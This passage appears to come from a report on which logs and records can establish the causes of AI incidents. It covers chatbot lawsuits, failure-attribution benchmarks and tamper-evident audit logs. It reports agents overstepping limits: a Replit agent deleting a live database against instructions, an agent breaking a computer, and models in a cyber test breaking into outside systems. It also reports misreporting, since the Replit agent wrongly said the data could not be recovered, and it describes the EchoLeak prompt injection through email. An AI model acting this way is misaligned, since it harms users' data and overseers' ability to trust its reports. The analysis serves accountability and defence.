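Rivers did not need to know why the chatbot had given that answer. Air Canada told him nothing about how the chatbot worked, so the answer could have come from an outdated script or a language model's hallucination. The cause would have mattered only if the airline had tried to recover the money from a supplier.

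Two other gaps in the evidence weakened Air Canada's case. It relied on terms in its tariff, the contract governing its fares, but never produced the text. Moffatt said an employee had quoted by telephone a bereavement fare of about C$380 per flight, and the airline offered no evidence of a different fare. Rivers drew an adverse inference, meaning he assumed that any evidence Air Canada had would not have helped it, and used Moffatt's figure. Including interest and fees, the airline had to pay C$812.02.

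A screenshot is easy to alter, and it contains only what the customer chose to capture. This one was enough because the airline had confirmed it in writing. If Air Canada had denied that its chatbot gave the answer, the tribunal would have needed the airline's log of the chat, assuming the airline had kept one.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, alleging that the chatbot encouraged him and that OpenAI designed it defectively. They had found the conversations by searching his devices after his death. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, argues that OpenAI's role would otherwise have stayed hidden.

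The complaint quotes the conversations at length and also relies on data about them. It alleges that OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 of his messages, 181 of them with a confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%. According to the complaint, OpenAI's usage data showed that by March 2025 he averaged 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT. The family uses these figures to argue that the company had the information it needed to intervene.

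The timing of the scores matters to that argument. OpenAI also offers moderation software to outside developers, so someone with a copy of old messages can score them later. Scores stored when the messages were sent would show what OpenAI's systems had already detected, while later scores would show only what they could have detected. The complaint presents its figures as scores from when the messages were sent, and OpenAI's dated records could confirm or refute that.

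The family also uses the system card for GPT-5, a later model, which includes self-harm test results for GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. Edelson PC read the card as showing that GPT-4o scored 100% on single questions but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. These results support an allegation that OpenAI tested GPT-4o badly before release, and a log of one user's conversations could not have supplied them. However, they are evidence of general causation and do not show which replies Adam received.

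OpenAI based its defence on the same conversations. In its answer to the complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death. It said the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help. It also cited his messages about risk factors that predated his use of ChatGPT and, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), his messages about reaching out to people in his life.

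In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the family had quoted "selective portions" of the chats. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. In December 2025, OpenAI added that the family wanted to keep only part of the transcripts sealed and that the company would follow the court's decision.

Both sides therefore have the conversations, and both may be describing them accurately, since a chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still give harmful replies at other times. It is harder to establish whether those replies caused his death, because the log can't show what he would have done without them. The log is also weak evidence about his life outside the chats, because it contains only what he chose to type about it. Medical records and testimony from people who knew him would be better evidence of that.

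### The suit by Suzanne Adams's estate

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft in December, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's delusion that she was conspiring against him. The Raines could search their son's devices for his chats, but Adams had never used ChatGPT, so the bank had no account of hers to search.

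According to the lawsuit, OpenAI declined to give the mother's estate the full history of her son's conversations with ChatGPT. The estate instead had his YouTube videos, which show him scrolling through his conversations for several hours. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, report that in these chats ChatGPT told him he was not mentally ill and agreed that his mother was watching him. The public chats include no specific conversation about killing her or himself.

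A single excerpt from the videos is enough to prove the estate's claim that ChatGPT affirmed a delusion. The estate also claims that ChatGPT never suggested seeing a mental health professional. Proving that requires the complete chat history, and the videos show only what Soelberg chose to film. OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals in the Raine case shows how much may depend on the messages that a complaint leaves out.

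Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) quotes the estate's lawyer, Jay Edelson, as saying that the chat logs "promise to document that pattern in detail". Edelson was predicting what the logs would show, since his client did not yet have them.

A company may have good reason to withhold one person's private conversations from another person's estate until a court orders their release, but courts can issue such orders quickly. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI until 17 April, about a week after she sued, to provide his chat logs to her lawyers. An order like this covers one account, but broad orders to preserve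 chat logs can also affect the privacy of users who are not involved in the dispute.

Soelberg's own estate has brought a separate suit in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause it because of the state case. He refused in April 2026, partly because what caused Adams's death and what caused her son's were not necessarily the same question, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The two courts may therefore read the same log for different purposes, since the passages about Adams matter most to her estate, while her son's estate is most concerned with those about his view of himself.

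Neither the Raine case nor the Adams case was close to a verdict in the latest reports. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) coordinated them with ten other suits in February 2026. OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam's father and First County Bank opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took over. Until then, the parties could not file motions about the disclosure of evidence, but they had to keep negotiating over disclosures already in dispute. A plaintiff without the logs could therefore ask OpenAI for them but could not ask the court to order OpenAI to hand them over.

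In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the new judge, Ethan Schulman, that the number of suits could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). He was still organising the plaintiffs' lawyers in August (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI in October, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count five more by private plaintiffs in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

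### Agents that deleted or broke something

An agent can do damage without a person acting on what it writes. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs programs on request. He had told the agent not to change anything without his permission, but according to his posts on X, it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives.

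Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back, and the agent answered that restoring an earlier version would not work. He tried it anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and announced that the company would separate customers' development databases from the ones their live applications use.

The conversation log was good evidence of Lemkin's instruction and the agent's answer, but it was misleading about whether he could recover the data. Listing the stored versions, or trying once to restore them, would settle that without any knowledge of the model. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" may also be misleading, since a model's account of its own behaviour may not describe what produced it.

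Lemkin's instruction was in the conversation, but the harness still let the agent run a command that deleted live data. A database log would identify the command and the account that ran it. To explain why the agent ignored the instruction, an investigator would also need to know whether the instruction was still in the text the model received when it issued the command, because a harness may shorten a long conversation.

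In a 2024 case cited by Ezell and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked an agent to find a computer on his network and connect to it. By his account, the agent connected, then upgraded the operating system's core and edited the file that controls how the machine starts, after which the computer would no longer boot. The list of commands the agent ran explains most of what went wrong. Comparing it with his request shows where the agent went beyond its task, and the edit to the start-up file is an obvious possible cause of the damage. The list does not show why the agent carried on after connecting.

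The disagreement over the July 2026 break-in, when models taking a cybersecurity test got into another organisation's systems, was also about the models' purpose. A record of network connections would be enough to show that they had left the test environment. To determine whether they were after the answer key or the scoring, an investigator would need the commands in order, with the files each one opened and the results it returned, because an agent may come across an answer key while looking for something else.

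### Grok's changed instructions

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects. Users could post screenshots of their messages and Grok's replies, but these didn't show the cause, which was in the system prompt that the model received with every conversation.

xAI explained that somebody had changed this prompt without authorisation in the early hours of 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change had violated its internal policies. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review.

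A model card written before the change could not have contained this explanation. A large collection of conversations would have been more useful. If the strange replies began worldwide within the same hour, the cause was much more likely a change at xAI than something users did. But the conversations would not show whether the company had changed the prompt, the model or some other software.

Outsiders needed a change record with the old wording, the new wording and the time of the change. To answer the fifth case question, the record would also have to identify who made the change and who, if anyone, approved it. xAI's public statement did not name the person who made the change.

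Some developers publish part of such a record. Ezell and colleagues could quote a sentence that Anthropic added to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's system prompt in September 2024, which told the model not to describe supposed recent events as unverified or rumours. But they had to guess why Anthropic added it. They thought the model had probably been giving confusing answers about news from after its training. Connecting a published prompt to a particular conversation still requires a log that identifies which version of the prompt was in use.

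### EchoLeak and the limits of a public advisory

In June 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Labs published their findings on a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's emails and documents. Instructions hidden in an email could make the assistant disclose confidential information without the user's knowledge. The researchers named the weakness EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it before they published. Outsiders knew what kind of attack had succeeded but could not see the run itself.

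In its advisory, Microsoft named the product and the type of weakness, and rated the weakness critical. It told customers they did not need to do anything because it had fixed the weakness on its own servers. It also reported no known attacks on customers. That was probably enough for a company deciding whether to install an update or warn its staff.

An advisory that gives only the type of weakness does not explain why the assistant followed an instruction from a stranger's email. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of such incidents into factors in the system, factors in its surroundings and errors in the agent's own processing. Poor screening of incoming text is a system factor, and the malicious email is a factor in the surroundings. A misunderstanding of whose instructions counted would be a processing error. Readers cannot judge from the type of weakness alone how much each contributed.

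For that, an outsider would need several records from the same run:

- the exact text that the model received, with the provenance of each passage, to check whether the harness had marked the email as untrusted
- the system prompt in force, to see what it told the model about instructions inside documents
- the result of any security filter, which may have missed the email or never examined it
- the tool calls and other outputs, to find the point at which confidential information left the system

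Ezell and colleagues would add the model's reasoning text, which they think could help explain how a malicious instruction succeeded. They observe that public incident databases usually lack this text, because companies contribute voluntarily and it may be sensitive.

Publishing a complete trace of a successful attack could help someone repeat it against a similar product. An investigator or an affected customer could instead receive the trace in confidence, while the public got a shorter account. The trace would show the text the model had followed but would not fully explain why its training had left it prone to follow that text. Testing possible explanations would require access to the same version of the model.

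### The coarsest sufficient record

The next table gives the least detailed record that would have been enough to answer each question, assuming both sides accept the record as genuine.

| Case | Question | Coarsest sufficient record |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | What did the chatbot tell the customer? | A screenshot of one answer |
| Raine | What did ChatGPT reply, and what had OpenAI's systems detected? | The full conversations, with moderation scores stored at the time |
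| Adams | Did ChatGPT ever suggest professional help? | The son's full conversations |
| Replit | Could the customer recover the data? | A list of restorable database versions |
| Shlegeris's computer | Where did the agent go beyond its task? | The request and the list of commands |
| July 2026 break-in | What was the attack aimed at? | Commands in order, with the files opened and the results |
| Grok | Why did it keep raising the same subject? | A dated record of changes to the system prompt |
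| EchoLeak | Why did the assistant comply? | A full trace with the provenance of each input, and access to the model version |

The less capable system sometimes required the more detailed record. A list of versions was enough to answer Lemkin's question about a coding agent, while the Adams estate needs every message from months of conversation for its claim about a chatbot, because it has to prove that something never happened. For Grok, a more detailed log of what users could see would not have helped, because the missing fact was a change xAI made before the conversations began.

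In Raine and Adams, no record in the table would settle whether the replies caused a death. The courts can use the logs to establish the order of events and rule out some accounts of what happened, but they will also need evidence about the people involved.

The table also benefits from hindsight. Air Canada could not have known in November 2022 that one answer about a refund would reach a tribunal. A company that stores only final answers will be unprepared for a question like the one about EchoLeak.

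## Experiments: which parts of a trace reveal the cause of a failure

An incident leaves only one set of records, so a case report can rarely show which parts were needed to find the cause. Researchers can test this by letting an agent fail and showing the same run to several readers, with different fields hidden each time. If readers stop finding the cause when a field is hidden, they needed that field. These experiments address the fourth case question (which step introduced the error).

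### Scoring failure attribution

In these tests, the reader, usually a language model, receives the trace of a failed run and has to name the responsible component and the decisive step. Many of the test systems divide the work among several agents, such as a planner, a web browser and a programmer, so the component is often one of these agents. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the agent is easier than naming the step because one agent may act many times in a run, so a reader can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

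In an example from *DeFA* (2026), one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another makes a mistake at step 16 when it uses the table to compare two rankings, and the wrong count appears at step 19. The cause of the failure is the mistake at step 16. A reader who chose step 12 would blame the wrong agent, and one who chose step 19 would identify only the result of the mistake.

Researchers define the decisive step differently. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, define it as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point at which failure became inevitable. They blame a fact-checking agent when it misses a fact that another agent invented.

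In the opticians' case, these definitions point to different steps. A search that also compared first names would not have matched the father's and daughter's accounts, so correcting the search at 09:14:05 would have been enough to prevent the loss. But the agent could still have asked for more details until 09:14:11, when its decision to delete the account made the loss inevitable. A court might divide the fault between the two steps, as the jury in Miami did between Tesla and the driver, but the benchmarks usually accept only one step as the correct answer.

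### Who&When and its successors

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, made this a standard test. It contains 184 failed runs in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. In early results that Chen and colleagues cite for comparison, a model identified the right agent in 51% to 54% of cases but the right step in only about 13%.

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve on this by training a small model for failure attribution. To obtain training examples, they went through failed runs one step at a time, had another model propose a correction to the step, and reran the rest of the run, stopping when a correction led to success. They also corrupted single steps in successful runs, so that they knew where the error was. The trained model found the right step in 43% of the shorter Who&When runs and 21% of the longer ones when it also had the correct answer to the task. Claude Sonnet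 4, a much larger general model, found it in 41% and 17%.

Later methods often focus on choosing what the reader sees. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, select the most unusual fifth of the steps and pass only these and their immediate neighbours to the reader. Their best combination found 72% of the agents and 50% of the steps. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, trace handovers between agents backwards from the final result. They found 45% to 47% of the steps with three models, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did no better than one of the two cheaper models.

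Long runs remain difficult. Luo and colleagues also tested their method on a benchmark whose runs average 156 steps. The method found the exact step in 22% to 24% of them, and its answers were off by about 35 steps on average. An investigator who relied on such a tool would still have to read much of the log.

One reason is that the consequences of an error can look worse than the error itself. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 takes the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent spends its later steps on failed attempts to recover. A reader looking for the most suspicious step may well choose one of those attempts.

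Another reason is that Who&When's logs contain what the agents produced but not everything they received, and better readers cannot make up for the missing inputs. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of Who&When's cases, developers could not reliably find the cause from such logs.

### A wrong reference that takes effect later

In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested which trace fields a reader needs to find the cause of a failure. They generated runs in which an agent system has to update one record, such as a ticket, a document or an order, and then check the result. In the faulty runs, they planted a wrong reference at an early step.

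Suppose the task is to update order A. An early component selects the label "current order", which the system's registry assigns to order B. Nothing looks wrong yet, because the log still gives A as the target. Every component after that one works correctly. Several steps later, one looks up the label and gets order B, the update tool changes B, and a final check reports that the wrong order has changed.

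The main set has 312 traces, including 216 faulty ones that form 108 pairs. The two runs in a pair have the same task, symptom and outcome, but the wrong reference enters at a different component in each. Five frontier models (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) read each trace in six versions. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best. The detection score, F1, penalises both missed failures and false alarms.

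| Version of the trace | What it keeps | Detection score | Originating step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything except the answers | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Content redacted | Event types, statuses and links, with the content blanked out | 78.9–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Metadata | Event types, statuses, links, tool names and arguments | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Structure only | Event types, statuses and links | 82.7–100% | 0% |
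| OpenTelemetry and OpenInference (two versions) | Generic fields for identity, tools, observations, status and links | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |

A company that stores only metadata could therefore detect almost every failure of this kind but be unable to locate its origin. It might also be misled, because with metadata alone, 97.9% of the models' answers named the update to the wrong record, which is where the damage appeared. If different suppliers had built the components, the supplier of the update tool would be blamed even though its tool had worked correctly.

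The low scores in the last row need some caution. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting traces, metrics and logs from software, and OpenInference adds conventions for AI applications, including model calls and retrieved material. Zhu and Pu used the same set of fields for both standards, keeping only those with a direct generic equivalent. A product that follows either standard can record more, so the scores apply to this sparse version and not necessarily to what deployed products record.

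### Which fields were enough

In a second experiment, Zhu and Pu divided the fields into seven groups and hid them selectively. They used 216 of the traces, 144 of them faulty. The list of events stayed visible throughout.

| Fields the models could see | Originating step found |
|---|---|
| All seven groups | 40.3–100% |
| All except the decision (which reference a component selected) | 0% |
| All except provenance (what each reference stood for, and the source documents) | 9.0–66.0% |
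| All except links between steps | 56.2–100% |
| All except tool inputs and changes of state | 81.2–100% |
| All except verifier evidence (the expected and actual targets) | 39.6–99.3% |
| All except final status and error messages | 41.0–100% |
| Identity, decision, provenance and verifier evidence | 86.1–100% |
| Decision, provenance and verifier evidence, without identity | 5.6–61.8% |
| Tool inputs and state, verifier evidence and final status | 0% |

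The zero for hidden decisions follows partly from the design. Without the decision, the two traces in a pair are identical. Any single answer can be right for at most one of them, so no reader could average more than 50%. The models did worse than that because 98.1% of their answers named the step that looked up the reference, which was never the origin. Zhu and Pu repeated the test with faults in which a component accepts evidence it should have questioned. GPT-5.6 Sol found 92% of the origins with the full trace and none without the decision. Those traces also become identical once the decision is hidden, so the repetition does not show how often diagnosing a real failure depends on this field.

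The results for the other fields are more informative because the experiment's design does not determine them in the same way. Four groups of fields were enough to find the origin of the failure in at least 86% of cases: who acted, what they decided, where the information came from and how the result differed from what it should have been. Details of the downstream effects alone did not help to find the origin, however thorough they were.

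The weakest model, Qwen 3.7 Max, even did better with the smaller record, finding at least 86.1% of the origins with these four groups but only 40.3% with all seven. Extra detail about later events may have led it to mistake the symptom for the origin. This supports Cobbe and colleagues' warning that recording everything can overwhelm the reader, although an organisation could still store the full trace and show investigators a selection.

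By this standard, the opticians' trace is incomplete. It includes the agent's identity and decision, but it lacks provenance because the full search result is missing. It also lacks verifier evidence because it contains no check of the deletion against what the manager wanted.

### When the evidence fits two causes

A reader should be able to recognise when an incomplete trace is not enough to identify the cause of a failure. Zhu and Pu tested this with pairs of traces that had different origins but looked identical to the models, which they instructed to report insufficient evidence in such cases. When most of the fields were hidden, no model gave a valid answer naming a single origin. When the traces kept as many fields as possible while remaining identical, the models often named a single origin anyway.

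| Model | Named one origin under the plain instruction | Named one origin when told to rule out alternatives first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

Some of these answers may have matched the hidden origin, but only by luck, just as a verdict against Red Cab in Thomson's example could be correct only by luck. The detail in the log probably made the answers seem better supported than they were. A company that uses a model to write its incident reports could therefore accuse a supplier or an employee on evidence that fits someone else equally well.

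When told to rule out alternatives, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer 34.0% of the cases that had a unique answer, up from 24.3%. That may be too cautious for a developer looking for a bug. But in a dispute about liability, an unnecessary "insufficient evidence" usually does less harm than a false accusation, because someone can still look for more records.

### Real failures

Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant from 220 failures that occurred naturally in three agent systems working on research questions, web tasks and software bugs. Unlike the traces in Who&When, each trace includes what every component received: its instructions, the earlier messages it could see and any context the software added. It also comes with a description of the system, including its design documents, its code, and the agents' prompts and tools. The next table gives the results for a reader that could search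 the trace.

| What the reader received | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, outputs and system description | 66% | 30% |
| Inputs and outputs | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs and system description | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

With the full record, the reader identified the right step in nearly 30 more of the 220 runs than with the outputs alone. Chen and colleagues report this as a 76% improvement, which is correct as a relative gain, but the starting point was low. Removing the system description lowered accuracy by seven points even when the reader had every input and output. This is some of the best experimental evidence that investigators need system-level documentation as well as the trace.

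Even so, readers with the full record missed the right step in about 70% of cases. Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several specialists. Readers found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of its runs but only 8% of those in the first third, perhaps because a bad plan can look reasonable until something fails much later.

Zhu and Pu also gave their five models 218 of the TraceElephant traces. The models found between 9.6% and 24.3% of the decisive steps, and none when the content was redacted. The lowest score is hardly better than the 8.7% accuracy that *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports for picking steps at random from TraceElephant.

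The newer models did worse than the readers in the original study, which suggests that the set-up was partly responsible. Zhu and Pu shortened every request to 3,000 characters by cutting the middle, which may have removed some of the inputs that Chen and colleagues had found useful. The original readers could also search the trace and had the correct answer to the task. When they weren't given that answer, their step accuracy fell from 30% to 26%.

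### Why planted faults are easier to find

The gap between planted and real failures has appeared in more than one experiment. Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of simple text classifier on two benchmarks, *Who&When Pro* (2026) and TraceElephant. *Who&When Pro* creates failures by replaying a successful run up to a chosen point and then inserting an error. The classifier found the exact step that caused the failure in 90.9% of cases from *Who&When Pro* and 27.1% of cases from TraceElephant.

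The difference is partly due to length, because the planted runs had about six recorded steps each and the real ones about 27. The classifier also had far more planted examples to learn from. But it still found 86.8% of the planted errors after Duan and colleagues masked the content words and removed the task descriptions. It may have learned to recognise how inserted errors are worded or formatted, which would not help with a real failure. The models in TelemetrySuffBench were not trained on its traces, so this explanation fits them less well. It probably helped them that each run contained one clean fault, in a field meant for that kind of information.

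The correct answer is uncertain for real failures. Before the experts who labelled TraceElephant discussed their disagreements, their agreement score was 0.72 on which component caused the failure and 0.64 on which step did, where 1 is perfect agreement, so some answers counted as wrong may have been defensible.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They argue that reading a finished transcript can't show whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. In one set of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful ones arrived through responses from online services. This doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous, because 84.6% of the test tasks that they could classify used the same route. They want researchers to change the suspected cause and rerun the agent from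 the same point.

Their objection applies to the labels in Who&When and TraceElephant, which people assigned mainly by reading, but not to the faults in TelemetrySuffBench, which Zhu and Pu inserted themselves. Zhu and Pu's evidence about which fields matter is therefore cleaner, but it comes from a narrow set of failures. They repeated the main tests on 216 new traces and got similar results, but those traces came from the same generator. A failure caused by a vague instruction or a poor plan might require other fields.

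None of these experiments measured how well a human investigator would do with the same traces. A person might tire of reading a 156-step log, but could ask the supplier for the missing search result, interview the shop manager or look at the database. The models had to answer from a fixed set of fields. There was also no reason to doubt those fields, because the researchers had recorded the runs themselves. In a real dispute, the log may come from the company under suspicion.

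## Proofs and experiments: whether a log can be trusted

If the company under suspicion wrote the log, an investigator has to consider what the company may have left out. Zhao approaches this problem through the claims companies make about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". Such a claim is auditable if the auditor can obtain the records and the claim specifies four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim "our agent is safe" can't be audited because it specifies none of these.

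When a company claims that every action met a policy, an audit can have three results. The records contradict the claim if they establish that at least one action broke the policy. They support it if there is evidence that they cover every action and that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record.

### One claim about emails

Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm claims that whenever the agent emailed an attachment outside the firm in March 2026, the email met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must first approve a grant, which is a permission that names the recipient and contains a fingerprint of the attachment. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does.

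The agent logs its own actions, an authorisation server logs the grants, and a mail gateway logs every delivery. Other teams run the server and the gateway, so the agent and its team can't alter those two logs.

At first the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It shows that the agent can email any address and that the firm has set up an approval step. The auditor cannot yet tell whether the claim about March is true, because a configuration does not record which emails the agent sent.

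The auditor then obtains all three logs for one email, numbered tx-19. The agent's log lists a grant. The server's log shows that a user approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment, and the gateway's log shows that the email was delivered four seconds later. This email met the policy, but it can't establish the claim, which covers the whole month.

Email tx-23 went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but neither that log nor the server's records a grant. If the server's log is complete for the relevant period, this email contradicts the claim. The user may well have wanted to send it, but P-7 requires a grant, and a confirmation logged by the agent's own interface does not count as a grant.

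For email tx-31, the agent's log again names no grant, but the firm lost that hour of the server's log when it moved its storage. The lost log may have recorded an approved grant, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor should call this email undecidable and report the lost log separately.

Finally, the auditor checks the agent's log as a whole. The log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The fourth email is also undecidable until another record identifies the sender.

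### Why the agent's log cannot support the claim

Suppose an auditor has only the agent's log, which lists two emails, both with valid grants. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so the auditor must reach the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't, so a rule that never gives a wrong verdict must return "undecidable".

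This proof by Zhao resembles the earlier argument about general descriptions, which also fit more than one history. The proof leads to three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent.

The first is coverage. Something other than the agent's own log must rule out unrecorded violations. One way to do this is to keep an independent record of every relevant action, so an auditor can check that each action in one record also appears in the other, and vice versa.

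The second is approval of the exact action. If only the agent records approvals, its log could be the same whether or not a person approved. If the independent record shows an approval but not the recipient, the person may have approved an email to somebody else. One approval can cover a batch of emails and still be checkable.

The third is completeness, which means that the log contains every event. It is separate from integrity, which means that nobody has altered the entries. Signing the two entries in the example does not help the auditor, because the signed log is still the same in both histories.

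A claim of this kind is easier to contradict than to support. One email and a complete log of grants are enough to show a violation, while support requires evidence about every email. If the verdict on a single disputed email is "undecidable", a court may still settle the dispute by applying the burden of proof, which often falls on the person harmed, or by drawing an adverse inference, as the tribunal did against Air Canada.

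The proof uses a simplified model in which the agent and the team that runs it may omit actions from their records but never invent them. The model also assumes that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and that an approval under someone's account came from that person. If the agent could also invent entries, more histories would be possible, which would make it no easier to support a claim and could make it harder to show a violation. For tx-23, the gateway's record shows that the email left the firm, but the auditor relies on the agent's own entry to know that the agent sent it.

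The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient. For example, a gateway log would not include any email the agent sent another way.

### What the record of one action needs

A log that lists every action may still lack the details needed to judge one of them. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the framework that Zhao extends, sets out five requirements for auditing an action. The table applies them to the opticians' trace.

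| Requirement | Auditor's question | Opticians' trace |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The agent deleted account 4982 |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Unclear whether there were earlier or blocked attempts |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply with the policy? | Cannot tell, because the rule for duplicates is missing |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The manager made the request, but the trace does not show who set approvals to automatic |
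| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | No protection against later edits |

The second requirement is easy to overlook. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that drafts an email, rewrites it after a policy check blocks it, and then gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent worked normally or found a way around the check.

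One missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check, however many events the log contains. A July draft from the IETF (2026), which develops internet standards, lists the minimum contents of an agent's audit record. The list includes the agent's identity, the tool it used and the action it requested, but not the action's details, such as the recipient of an email. An auditor with only these fields could not check compliance with P-7.

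Nian and colleagues propose that developers publish an Auditability Card, based on the model card. It would list which actions and phases the system records, which policies an auditor can check, whether the chain of responsibility can be recovered, how the records are protected and what happens if logs are missing. Like a model card, it is system-level documentation, but it describes the decision-level evidence readers can expect.

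There is also evidence that better records are practical. One checkpoint examined each tool call before it ran and wrote a signed, hash-chained record of it. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model's response usually takes at least a second.

Their scale for evidence integrity has four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained, and signed. The agent's log in the email example reached the top level but lacked an email that the gateway had delivered.

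### What hash chains and signatures prove

Suppose the opticians' supplier had kept the trace as a hash chain, with each line containing a fingerprint of the line before it. If a technician later changed "automatic" to "approved by manager" in the 09:14:12 line, the fingerprint in the 09:14:13 line would no longer match, and anyone who checked the chain would notice.

However, a supplier with full control of the log could change the line and recompute every later fingerprint. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI-designed genomes, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. It also notes that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If the supplier removed the last two lines of the opticians' trace, the remaining four would pass every check. They would show an agent that proposed deleting the daughter's account but never deleted it.

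A common safeguard is to give another party the latest fingerprint and the number of entries at regular intervals. The supplier could then not rewrite or remove earlier entries without causing a mismatch.

Some methods assume that the logging machine is trustworthy at first. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect the entries a machine made before an attacker took it over, which helps little if the harness was unreliable from the start. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a system that works without trusting the keeper of the log. It arranges the fingerprints in a tree, so the keeper needs only about 3 KB of data to prove that an event is in a log of 80 million events, where a simple chain might need 800 MB. But at least one honest auditor has to keep asking for such proofs,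 and a malicious source can still "insert garbage" into the log.

A signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the exact contents of an entry, but not that the contents are true. Outsiders can't forge the signature, and the signer will find it hard to disown. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an internet standard by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, explains that public registration of signed statements does not prevent dishonesty but makes the signer answerable for it. If another record exposes a signed entry as false, the entry could become evidence against the company that signed it.

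| What happened to the log | Hash chain alone | Chain with its latest fingerprint held elsewhere | Independent record of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody edited one entry | Detectable | Detectable | Detectable |
| The owner rewrote or shortened the chain | Not detectable | Detectable for entries before the last deposit | Detectable |
| The harness never wrote an entry | Not detectable | Not detectable | Detectable |
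| The harness wrote a false entry | Not detectable | Not detectable | Detectable |

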